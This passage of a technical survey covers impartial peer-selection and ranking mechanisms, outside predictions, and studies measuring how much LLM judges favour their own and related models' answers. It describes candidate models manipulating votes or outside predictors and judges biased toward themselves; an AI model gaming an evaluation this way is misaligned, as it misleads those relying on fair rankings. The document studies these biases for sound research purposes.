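A simpler partition rule gives every group the same number of places. Aziz and colleagues give an example where this fails. Eighteen agents, in three groups of six, compete for six places. The first group gives all its points to the second, and the other two groups give all theirs to four members of the first. Equal places would put two members of the third group among the winners, although nobody gave them any points. Exact Dollar Partition gives four places to the first group and two to the second. But it can also select weak agents, because one outstanding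 agent in a weak group can raise that group's quota enough to bring in weak members.

### Credible Subset and PeerNomination

Kurokawa and colleagues proposed another rule, Credible Subset, in 2015. It first finds every agent who would be among the top k if its own scores for others did not count. These are the actual top k and a few agents just below them, p in number. With probability (k + p)/(k + m) the rule draws k winners at random from this list, and otherwise it selects nobody. Everyone on the list therefore wins with the same probability,

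(k + p)/(k + m) × k/(k + p) = k/(k + m),

and no agent's own scores affect whether it is on the list.

With 30 places and nine reviews each, this probability is 30/39, or about 77%. If nobody is just below the top 30, the rule selects nobody 23% of the time. Aziz and colleagues note that preventing this would make the rule manipulable.

PeerNomination, which Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) introduced in *PeerNomination*, drops the requirement to fill exactly k places. It considers each agent separately:

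1. Set the nomination quota at m × k/n, so that if a quarter of the agents can win, each reviewer nominates the top quarter of those it reviews.
2. If the quota is not a whole number, let the next agent on each reviewer's list count as nominated with a probability equal to the fraction.
3. Select every agent whom at least half of its reviewers nominate.

Suppose twelve models all review one another for three places. The quota is 11 × 3/12 = 2.75, so each model nominates its top two choices and, with probability 0.75, its third. A model wins if at least six of the other eleven nominate it. As under majority with default, a model can't improve its own chances by marking down a rival.

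The drawback is that the number of winners varies. Mattei and colleagues give an example with three agents and one place, in which each agent comes first on one list and second on another. Each agent then wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others. Nobody wins with probability 1/27, and all three win with probability 8/27.

In larger groups with accurate reviewers, the number of winners stays close to k. With 130 agents, nine reviews each and 30 places, the average is slightly above 27, and raising the quota by 0.13 brings it to about 30. The organiser must choose this adjustment before seeing the reports. Otherwise an agent could gain by submitting a report that reduces the number of winners, which would lead the organiser to raise the quota.

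### How much accuracy the rules lose on average

Aziz and colleagues based their simulations on a grant programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They used 130 agents who each gave and received 5 to 15 reviews, with 15 to 35 places and three to six groups. They generated the reviews with a Mallows model, in which every reviewer sees the same true ranking with random errors. The model's noise parameter ranges from 0, for no errors, to 1, for random rankings. They set it to 0.5 in their main comparisons.

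The baseline gave an agent more points the higher each reviewer ranked it, and the k agents with the most points won. This method is not impartial, but the simulated agents did not exploit that. Mattei and colleagues used nearly the same setup, with 120 agents, 5 to 11 reviews each, four groups and 1,000 runs per setting.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count (not impartial) | Baseline | Exactly k |
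| Exact Dollar Partition | About one more wrong choice than the baseline among 30 winners | Exactly k |
| Partition with equal places | About two more wrong choices than the baseline among 30 winners | Exactly k |
| PeerNomination | Close to the baseline with nine reviews each; better than Exact Dollar Partition except with five | k on average |
| Credible Subset | Equal to the baseline when it selects anyone | k or none |

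Exact Dollar Partition therefore loses about 3% of the winners on average, and about 7% in the worst runs. The spread of its results was also nearly 20% smaller than that of the rule with equal places. When Mattei and colleagues varied the number of groups from two to ten, the accuracy of both partition rules fell by 3 to 4%. PeerNomination uses no groups, so this did not affect it. It usually selected slightly more than k agents, but it kept its overall advantage when Exact Dollar Partition had to select the same number.

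These losses are much smaller than the worst-case ratios allow. With 30 places to fill, the k-group rule guarantees only 63% of the best possible total. Cembrano and colleagues noted in 2024 that Exact Dollar Partition and PeerNomination have no comparable guarantee.

Most of the gap comes from differences in the votes. In the k-group rule's worst case, a single agent votes, so the result depends entirely on where the lottery puts that agent and its nominees. In the simulations, 130 agents submit more than a thousand reviews that largely agree, so an impartial rule picks nearly all the same winners as a plain count and differs mainly on borderline agents. The simulations also use a different measure, the share of winners that two rules have in common. Under that measure, replacing the 30th best agent with the 31st counts as a full mistake, although it would hardly change the winners' total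 votes.

Credible Subset is an exception because it does as badly on average as in the worst case. Each of the top k agents wins with probability k/(k + m), no matter how clear the votes are. More reviews make the rule worse. With 30 places, going from nine reviews to 15 lowers this probability from 77% to 67%.

The simulations may understate the losses when judges make serious mistakes. Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* that a noise level of 0.5 is mild. At this level, few reviewers who must nominate the best three of nine agents make even one error. They become reasonably likely to get two of the three wrong only at a noise level of about 0.95.

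Lev and colleagues therefore tested PeerNomination with unreliable reviewers and added a version that gives less weight to reviewers who often disagree with others. To keep it impartial, they arranged the reviews so that no agent could lower the weight of its own reviewers. In one test, 200 agents competed for 40 places, and half the reviewers gave rankings that mostly contradicted the true order. The best version still found more than 40% of the true top 40, compared with 20% for a random draw. The method depends on enough accurate reviewers to identify the unreliable ones.

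A Mallows model also assumes that reviewers make their errors independently. If all the judges like the same style of writing, the simulation cannot represent this as an error. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, where their model of conference reviewing counts a taste that every reader shares as quality. The small losses in the table therefore show how well a rule preserves the reviewers' common opinion, which may be wrong.

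A loss of one winner in thirty is small compared with how much panels of human reviewers disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, roughly half of one committee's accepted papers failed to get past the other in each of those years.

### When the best reviewer is in the same group

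The simulations treat all reviewers as equally competent. In practice, the best judge of an agent's work may be in that agent's own group, and a partition rule would then bar it from reviewing that work.

Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) measured this loss in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*. They gave each reviewer-paper pair a similarity score between 0 and 1 for how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper. They compared the highest total similarity that an assignment of papers could reach with and without splitting reviewers into two groups that review only each other's papers.

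A random split keeps at least half of the total on average. If each agent gives m reviews, no method of splitting can guarantee more than (m + 1)/(2m + 1), which is 2/3 for one review and 4/7 for three. Three agents are enough to show the limit for one review. Suppose agent 1 is the only expert on agent 2's work, agent 2 on agent 3's, and agent 3 on agent 1's. Any split into two groups puts two of the agents together and loses one of the three expert reviews.

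The result was better on real data from ICLR 2018, another machine-learning conference. Dhull and colleagues took 883 of its papers and matched each with one author as its reviewer. Splitting the reviewers into two groups at random lost less than 20% of the similarity. With one review per paper, a more careful method lost less than 1%. It starts from the best assignment without groups and links each reviewer to the author whose paper they review, until the links form a loop. It then places the members of each loop alternately in the two groups. A loop with an even number of members loses no matches, and one with an odd number loses only its weakest match.

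Splitting is harder because many researchers write several papers and most papers have several authors. With the conference's real authorship and three reviews per paper, a random split lost 16.8% of the similarity and an adapted version of the careful method lost 11.7%. Excluding the 53 reviewers who had more than three papers reduced the loss to 8.9%.

With 2m + 1 groups instead of two, the rule can keep all of the best assignment, but the organiser must then choose winners separately within more, smaller groups, which makes the results less reliable. Averages also don't show the effect on individual papers. Dhull and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a split can leave a paper without any expert reviewer even though every paper could have had one without the split.

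### Ranking everyone

A ranking rule is impartial if no agent's report can change that agent's own rank. This is stricter than impartial selection because each agent now has a stake in its exact rank, not only in whether it wins.

Holzman and Moulin (2011) state in *Impartial ranking of peers* that only two kinds of ranking rule are impartial when there are three agents. One always gives the same ranking. The other fixes one agent's rank in advance and lets that agent decide the order of the other two.

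With three agents, no two can both influence the ranking if neither can change its own rank. Such an agent can at most swap the other two. Suppose agent 1 could swap agents 2 and 3 by changing its report, and agent 2 could likewise swap agents 1 and 3. If both changed their reports at once, each would move to agent 3's old rank, because the other's change would move it there and its own change could not affect its rank. Two agents cannot share a rank, so this is impossible.

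Holzman and Moulin found rules for four or more agents under which every agent can reach every rank and has some influence. In their basic rule for four agents, each agent submits only a 0 or a 1, and the rule can produce 15 of the 24 possible rankings. The messages have no natural meaning, so the rule uses very little of what the agents know.

With six or more agents, an impartial rule can also return the ranking that everyone reports, if they all report the same one. Holzman and Moulin's construction names three leaders, whose reports first settle the leaders' own ranks impartially. The leaders then choose a fourth agent and its rank, these four choose a fifth, and so on. An agent joins the decision only after its own rank is final. Drawing the leaders at random treats the agents equally, but under this rule, ranking an agent higher can sometimes worsen its final position.

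In *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018) designed randomised impartial rules that provably stay close to ordinary ways of combining rankings, which are not impartial. Their experiments also suggested that the rules are practical. This matters more for a leaderboard than the result for three agents, because an organiser can keep a familiar method and accept some random deviation from it.

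### Telescope time and research grants

In 2009, Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari proposed that astronomers applying for telescope time rank one another's proposals. Applicants whose rankings agreed with the other reviewers' would receive a bonus for their own proposals, to encourage honest work.

The NSF later tried a version of this in its programme for sensors and sensing systems. According to Aziz and colleagues, the programme had 131 proposals in 2014, and each applicant reviewed seven. The organisers combined the rankings by points and gave bonus points for agreement with the consensus.

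This method is not impartial, because an applicant's reviews affect its own score. The bonus also encourages conventional choices. A reviewer who sees promise in an unusual proposal but expects others to dislike it does better by ranking it low. Aziz and colleagues compare this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people try to guess what others will choose instead of saying what they think. Dropping the bonus would remove the pressure to conform but leave applicants with a reason to mark down their rivals. Cembrano and colleagues (2024) also object that the bonus favours the projects of accurate reviewers, which need not be the best projects.

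Mattei and colleagues nevertheless describe the pilot's results as encouraging. An impartial rule would have removed the motives to conform and to mark down rivals, but it would not have removed favouritism. In one study that Olckers and Walsh review, entrepreneurs competing for loans slanted their reports in favour of friends and family.

The largest trial was at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, where applicants rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Arbuzov and colleagues cite results from five rounds with more than 8,000 proposals. The applicants' rankings showed the same systematic trends as those of the earlier expert panels, and they varied about as much as the panellists' individual scores had before discussion. This suggests that competitors can judge about as well as a panel. However, ALMA also began hiding applicants' and reviewers' names from each other when it introduced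 this system, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

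## Adding a prediction from outside the group

The limits in the previous sections apply to rules that use only the votes. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano and colleagues asked how much better an impartial rule can do if it also uses a prediction from outside the group of which agents will have the most nominations. They suggest the prediction could come from a language model that takes no part in the vote, or from a human expert.

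The idea comes from research on algorithms that use predictions which may be wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field, which began with problems such as caching and scheduling. The field has had less influence on the theory of voting, and *Shortlisting* (2026) notes that surprisingly few papers on collective decisions use predictions.

### Consistency and robustness

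Researchers judge such a rule by two approximation ratios:

- **Consistency** is the ratio the rule guarantees when the prediction is right.
- **Robustness** is the ratio the rule guarantees whatever the prediction is.

When the rule selects one winner, the prediction names one agent and is right if no other agent has more nominations. If the agent with the most nominations has Δ of them, a rule with consistency α selects an agent with at least αΔ nominations on average when the prediction is right. If the rule has robustness β, the average is at least βΔ even when the prediction is wrong.

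Always choosing the predicted agent is impartial and has a consistency of 1, but its robustness is 0, because the predicted agent may have no nominations. Ignoring the prediction and running the permutation mechanism gives a consistency and robustness of 1/2. No impartial rule that selects one winner without a lottery has a robustness above 0.

If the participants have an interest in the result, their votes are not a reliable check on the prediction. *Mechanism Design with Predictions* (Xu and Lu, 2022) explains that an agent who would do better if the prediction were dropped can misreport to make it look wrong.

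In the five-agent example, A, C and D nominate B, while B and E nominate C. Suppose the prediction is B, and the rule selects B if it has more nominations than anyone else and runs the permutation mechanism otherwise. If everyone nominates honestly, B wins. If C withdraws its nomination of B, B and C tie at two nominations each, so the rule runs the permutation mechanism and C's chance of winning rises from 0 to 38%.

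### Moving the predicted agent back in the order

Cembrano and colleagues instead use the prediction before looking at any votes. Their ρ-permutation mechanism changes only the order in which the permutation mechanism goes through the agents:

1. Choose a confidence parameter ρ between 1/2 and 1.
2. Give the predicted agent the number ρ, and give every other agent a random number between 0 and 1.
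3. Run the permutation mechanism on the agents from the lowest number to the highest.

The permutation mechanism mainly counts the nominations an agent receives from agents earlier in the order, so a late position helps. With ρ = 1, the predicted agent always goes last. The rule is impartial because the permutation mechanism is impartial for any fixed order and no agent's vote affects the order.

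Both guarantees hold because, for any order, the winner has at least as many nominations as any other agent receives from the agents ahead of it. The earlier results rely on the same fact.

Suppose the prediction is right. Each of the predicted agent's Δ nominators comes before it with probability ρ, so on average it receives ρΔ nominations from agents ahead of it. The winner has at least as many, which gives a consistency of ρ.

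Suppose the prediction is wrong. An ordinary nominator comes before the favourite with probability 1/2. If the predicted agent also nominated the favourite, it comes before the favourite with probability only 1 − ρ. No nominator has a lower probability than this, so the robustness is at least 1 − ρ.

Only one vote can suffer in this way. If the favourite has Δ nominations, the same calculation guarantees a share of at least

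1/2 − (ρ − 1/2)/Δ.

With ρ = 1, this is 0 when the favourite has one nomination but 0.45 when it has ten. The robustness of 0 therefore applies to a vote in which the predicted agent casts the only ballot.

The five-agent example is less extreme. With ρ = 1, different predictions give these results:

| Predicted agent | B wins | C wins | Winner's average nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 62% | 38% | 2.6 |
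| B | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| C | 33% | 67% | 2.3 |
| E | 75% | 25% | 2.75 |

Naming C by mistake lowers the average only slightly, but naming E, which has no nominations, raises it, because E then goes last and its vote for C never counts.

A prediction can also be nearly right. Let η be the predicted agent's shortfall as a share of the favourite's nominations, so that η is 0.1 if the predicted agent has nine and the favourite ten. A rule with consistency α and robustness β then secures at least the larger of α(1 − η) and β. In the example, this lower bound is 0.81 when ρ = 0.9.

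The decline is not always gradual. Xu and Lu describe an auction in which the seller offers the item to the bidder with the highest predicted value, at a price equal to that prediction. If the prediction is even slightly too high, this bidder drops out, and the seller may get far less from the others.

### Why the two guarantees cannot add up to more than 1

The ρ-permutation mechanism has a consistency of ρ and a robustness of 1 − ρ, which add up to 1. Two agents are enough to prove that no impartial rule for one winner can do better. Let the prediction be agent 1, and consider three votes:

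- **Only agent 2 votes, for agent 1.** The prediction is right, so agent 1 must win with probability at least α.
- **Only agent 1 votes, for agent 2.** The prediction is wrong, so agent 2 must win with probability at least β.
- **Both vote for each other.** Compared with the first case, only agent 1's ballot has changed, so agent 1 still wins with probability at least α. Compared with the second, only agent 2's ballot has changed, so agent 2 still wins with probability at least β.

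The two chances in the last case cannot add up to more than 1, so α + β is at most 1. Other agents who neither vote nor receive votes don't change the argument.

A larger ρ therefore improves the guarantee when the predictor is right and weakens it when the predictor is wrong. If the predictor is right a fraction q of the time, the average guarantee is qρ + (1 − q)(1 − ρ). This exceeds 1/2, the guarantee without a prediction, only if the predictor is right more than half the time.

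### Why not toss a coin?

A simpler rule has the same two guarantees. With probability 2ρ − 1 it chooses the predicted agent outright, and otherwise it runs the ordinary permutation mechanism. When the prediction is right, this secures (2ρ − 1) + (2 − 2ρ)/2 = ρ. When it is wrong, only the second part counts, which leaves 1 − ρ. (Cembrano and colleagues give the probability of choosing the predicted agent as ρ, but that would produce a consistency of (1 + ρ)/2 and a robustness of (1 − ρ)/2.)

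The coin toss can select the predicted model even when the vote is unanimous for a different model. Suppose ρ is 3/4 and twelve models vote, eleven of which nominate only the twelfth. The twelfth is not the predicted model. The coin toss still selects the predicted model half the time. The ρ-permutation mechanism selects the unanimous choice whenever it comes third or later in the order, which happens about 82% of the time.

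The difference is largest at ρ = 1, where the coin toss always picks the predicted agent and the votes have no effect. The ρ-permutation mechanism only puts that agent last, so a well-supported rival can still win.

### One vote each

If every agent must nominate exactly one other, using a prediction reduces robustness much less. With ρ = 1, the rule has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 1/2.

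When the prediction is right, putting the predicted agent last guarantees that the winner is either that agent or one with as many nominations. Even when the prediction is wrong, compulsory voting ensures that the winner has at least one nomination, because the first agent in the order must nominate somebody who comes later. If the most-nominated agent has two nominations, the winner therefore has at least half as many.

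For a favourite with more nominations, the guarantee is higher. If Δ is even, it is

(3Δ − 2)/(4Δ),

or 0.63 for four nominations and 0.70 for ten. Without a prediction, the permutation mechanism guarantees 0.70 and 0.73. A wrong prediction therefore costs little once the favourite is popular.

An organiser can also use the prediction with some probability q and a fully random order otherwise. This gives a consistency of 2/3 + q/3 and a robustness of 2/3 − q/6, so consistency rises by two points for each point of robustness lost. Cembrano and colleagues proved that the two cannot add up to more than 3/2. Always using the prediction (q = 1) reaches this limit.

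### Two or more places

When two agents can be selected, a prediction can help without weakening the worst-case guarantee. Cembrano and colleagues take the bidirectional permutation mechanism, whose ratio is 1/2 for any fixed order, and put the two predicted agents at opposite ends. Each of them then comes last in one of the two passes, after all the others. The consistency is therefore 1, and the robustness remains 1/2. In the five-agent example, B and C both win if they are at the two ends.

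This rule needs no lottery. It can be extended to k places by choosing k − 2 of the predicted agents outright and filling the other two places with the two-way rule. The consistency is again 1 and the robustness is 1/k, which equals the best known deterministic guarantee without predictions for a group of any size.

Rules with a lottery are more robust when there are many places. The ρ-partition mechanism adapts the k-group rule and uses the prediction to keep good agents out of each other's groups:

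1. Put one predicted agent in each of the k groups, and assign everyone else to a group at random.
2. Within each group, give the predicted agent the number ρ and the others random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Choose each group's winner in the same way as the k-group rule.

The consistency is

1 − (1 − ρ)/k.

A predicted agent can miss a vote only if the voter lands in the same group, which has a probability of at most 1/k, and comes later in the order, which then has a probability of 1 − ρ. The robustness is

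(1 − 2ρ/(k + 1)) × (1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k).

The first factor accounts for votes lost because the voter and the agent it nominated are in the same group. The second reflects the risk that a group contains none of the k most nominated agents.

For k = 10 and ρ = 1/2, the consistency is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. The robustness is (1 − 1/11) × (1 − 0.9^10), or 0.909 × 0.651, which is about 0.59. Without a prediction, the k-group rule guarantees 0.62.

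| Places | Ratio without a prediction | Consistency, ρ = 1/2 | Robustness, ρ = 1/2 | Robustness, ρ = 1 (consistency 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.833 | 0.528 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.900 | 0.560 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.950 | 0.592 | 0.533 |
| 30 | 0.629 | 0.983 | 0.618 | 0.597 |

For two places, the two-way rule is better than either version. For ten, a wrong prediction lowers the ρ-partition mechanism's guarantee by about three percentage points, while a correct one raises it by more than thirty. The prediction doesn't have to name all ten agents correctly. With ρ = 1/2, the guarantee is higher than without a prediction as long as the ten predicted agents together have at least about two thirds of the best possible total.

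Better rules may exist. For three places and a consistency of 1, Cembrano and colleagues showed only that no rule can have a robustness above 2/3, which is well above the 0.352 in the table.

### Who can supply the prediction

All these results treat the prediction as fixed while the agents vote. If a candidate's report can change the prediction, the rule is no longer impartial. Suppose two models nominate each other and ρ is 0.9. The predicted model wins 90% of the time, so a model that can get itself predicted instead of its rival raises its chance of winning from 10% to 90%. An outside model that reads the candidates' reviews of one another before making its prediction would give them this opportunity.

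Models can still influence a prediction drawn from past results, but only for later rounds. Xu and Lu suggest using records of earlier bids as predictions in repeated auctions, and a leaderboard could similarly use last month's ranking. Each month's selection would be impartial on its own, but a model could mark down a rival this month to keep it from becoming next month's prediction. The organiser must also fix ρ before seeing the votes, because otherwise the votes could influence how much weight the prediction gets.

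Even if the predictor never sees the agents' reports, candidates may still be able to influence it through their own work. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent who understands a predictor may manipulate its inputs. If an outside model predicts the winner by reading the candidates' answers, a developer could train a candidate to write in a style that raises its predicted chance of winning. Impartiality does not rule this out, because it covers only what agents report about others.

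#### Predictors with relatives among the candidates

A predictor that is not a candidate may still be related to one. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured models from their own family by an average of 6.7 percentage points, even though no judge scored its own answers. If a Llama model supplies the prediction and another Llama model is a candidate, the prediction can favour that candidate in the same way. The rule remains formally impartial, because this bias does not come from any candidate's report.

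Choosing a judge from outside the candidates' model families may not be enough to make it impartial. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned copies of a small model on answers written by different large models, then used the large models as judges. In most pairings, the judges favoured the copies trained on their own answers, even though the copies belonged to another family. The bias was weaker, but still present, when the judge was only related to the model that had written the training answers.

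Asking the predictor to declare a conflict of interest would not solve this. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify answers from the models they had helped train, their accuracy was close to chance. The organiser would need to know what each candidate was trained on, which developers often don't disclose. A safer source of predictions is a separate test with an answer key, because it can be scored without a judge that has preferences.

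Robustness limits the damage, because it holds whether the prediction is biased or simply mistaken. But it guarantees only a level of support for the winner, measured in nominations, and a biased predictor can decide a close race without lowering that support. When two models nominate each other, the winner has one nomination either way, and the predicted model wins with probability ρ.

#### Predicting votes or predicting quality

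In these theorems, whether a prediction is "right" depends on the votes, not on the models' quality, and the same is true of the approximation ratio. If the models on a panel all favour a certain style, a predictor that favours the same style will often be right, and the rule will follow the panel's bias more closely. A predictor that identifies the better model will count as wrong if the panel votes for another.

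An organiser might still want the second predictor. If C is the better model in the five-agent example, naming it raises its chance of winning from 38% to 67%, although the winner's average number of votes falls. Only the robustness guarantee covers this use, not the consistency guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues caution that using a language model as a predictor brings no guarantee without a new model and proof. But here the predictor only has to name agents, so the existing theorems apply however it arrives at the names. Only experiments can show how often a language model would name the right ones.

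Cembrano and colleagues, who presented their rules at NeurIPS in 2025, left such experiments to future work and suggested combining the outputs of different language models as a test. No such test appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The closest study is the twelve-model experiment by Margalit and colleagues, who cite the research on impartial selection but rank the models by ordinary peer scores. Two of their question sets, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, have known answers, so a follow-up could turn the peer scores into nominations, use accuracy on one set as the prediction, and check the selected models' accuracy on the other.

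## How much AI judges favour themselves and their family

An impartial rule stops agents from improving their own chances of selection, but it doesn't correct other biases in their reports. How much this matters depends on how strongly AI judges favour their own answers and those of related models. Published estimates differ widely, mainly because favouritism is hard to separate from real differences in quality.

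### Why a high self-score proves little

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models answer the same prompts and then judge both sets of answers. Qwen2.5-72B's win rate against Llama-3.1-70B was 52.3% when Qwen was the judge, 50.0% when Llama was the judge, and 54.5% when a panel of three other models judged. Measured against the panel, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did, and Llama favoured itself.

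Chen, Wang and colleagues express the problem in a formula. Let δ be the amount by which the judge's own answer is better than its rival's, and b the extra credit the judge gives an answer for being its own. The probability that the judge prefers its own answer is then

σ(δ + b),

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A win rate depends only on the sum δ + b, so an unbiased judge with excellent answers can look the same as a biased judge with average ones.

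Bias can also go unnoticed. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) simulates a judge that writes worse answers than the other models but overrates them, so its self-scores look normal. Comparing a judge's self-scores with human scores isn't enough to show self-bias either, because the judge may be lenient with everyone.

### Questions with known answers

One solution is to use questions whose answers a program can check. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The models judged each pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right.

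Strong models were mostly justified in preferring their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. These figures are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. For example, if it were right on 96 of 100 such questions and chose all of its right answers and 86% of its four wrong ones, it would choose itself about 99 times, and 96 of those choices would be correct.

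Even the 86% need not be favouritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and keeping the rival answer the same. They counted only the difference as self-preference:

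P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer).

Repeating four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons, left only 10.4% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 percentage points in mathematics and 19 in general knowledge, although the mathematics figure comes from only 20 questions. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the mathematics figure fell from 31% to −5%.

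The controlled figure is useful for explaining a judge's errors, and the uncontrolled figure for measuring how often the judge benefits from them. Suppose a judge accepts its own mistake and would accept the same mistake from anyone else. Under the control, this rightly counts as poor judgment, but the judge's wrong answer still beats a right one.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear criteria prevent the bias. Their judges decided whether an answer met a specific requirement, such as a computer program passing a particular test, rather than comparing answers. The researchers divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

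In programming, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its ratio of 20 comes from a small share of its verdicts. On a simpler instruction-following benchmark, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two results were statistically significant. Clear criteria therefore don't reliably remove self-preference, but they limit how many verdicts it can affect when the judge is accurate.

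### Judgments from third parties

Most tasks have no answer key, so researchers often compare a judge's verdicts with those of models outside the contest. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured bias as the win rate a judge gave itself minus the win rate it received from a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In a check of 100 comparisons, the panel's verdicts matched those of human annotators 74% of the time.

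By this measure, small models were the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 0.5 billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. But a judge that chose winners at random could get a similar score. It would give itself a win rate of 50%, which is 42 points too high if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time.

Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed data from this research and found that the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, did behave much like a coin toss. It chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time. The 32B version was a better judge but favoured itself. It chose its own inferior answers 22.3% of the time, 11.9 points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers.

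Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 prompts and two outside models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 series, score the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, once in each order.

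The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline: how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured the others, and three were close to neutral.

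Some of these results mean little, because seven of the 20 models often failed to recognise even a clearly better answer, and four of those seven did hardly better than chance. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured others by more than eight, and three were in between.

The baseline corrects for how consistently a judge chooses, but not for which styles it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will appear to favour itself. Claude's negative result could likewise mean that it prefers a style it seldom uses.

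### Separating the effects statistically

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate quality, leniency and both kinds of favouritism at once. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + self-bias + family bias + error.

Each judge has its own leniency and β, which measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term applies only to answers from other models in its family.

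Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three trained annotators also rated each answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, while two older Claude models hardly did. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

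The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. They could still change a ranking, because the best models' scores were very close. The method assumes that humans and AI judges share other preferences, such as a liking for longer answers. If they don't, the method can count that difference as self-preference.

### Comparing judges on the same candidate

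Awuni and colleagues found a way to remove the effect of quality without human scores or an answer key. Four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures only family preference.

Every comparison divides one point between two answers. If a judge picks different winners in the two orders, each answer gets half a point. Let P(j, c) be the average share that a judge from family j gives to candidates from family c. It has three parts:

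P(j, c) = 1/2 + b_c + g_jc.

Here b_c is the general strength of family c according to all the judges, and g_jc is the extra support that judge j gives it. The b values add up to zero across families. The g values add up to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

The obvious way to measure the bias of family f's judge is to compare its support for its own family with its support for the other three:

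P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other candidates = 4/3 × (b_f + g_ff).

This mixes family preference with strength. Comparing the judges' support for the same candidate family avoids the problem:

P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges = 4/3 × g_ff.

Every term in the second comparison contains the same b_f, so b_f cancels. The factor 4/3 appears because the other three judges' g values for family f must add up to −g_ff.

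| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Naive gap (points) | Corrected lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 7.6 |

The naive gap correlates at 0.95 with the families' strength. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair, although both give their own family the same lift. The corrected lift is positive for all four families and averages 6.7 points, or 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1.

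The lift is relative, so it cannot show whether the Gemma judge overrates Gemma or the other judges underrate it. A related judge might also notice real merits that the others miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues added two human annotators' verdicts to their analysis, using 248 comparisons on which the two agreed. The estimated family effect hardly changed. But the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the comparisons they labelled, so the test could have missed small differences in quality.

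The lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 variants of the analysis. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

The order of the answers also had a large effect. When the researchers reversed it, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Random errors alone cannot explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p in either order, it changes its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2.

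Averaging the two orders removes a pure preference for the first answer, but it also hides any family preference in cases where the judge changed its choice. Among choices that stayed the same in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. This is not a better estimate, because some judges were much more consistent than others and so count for more in it.

### Why the studies disagree

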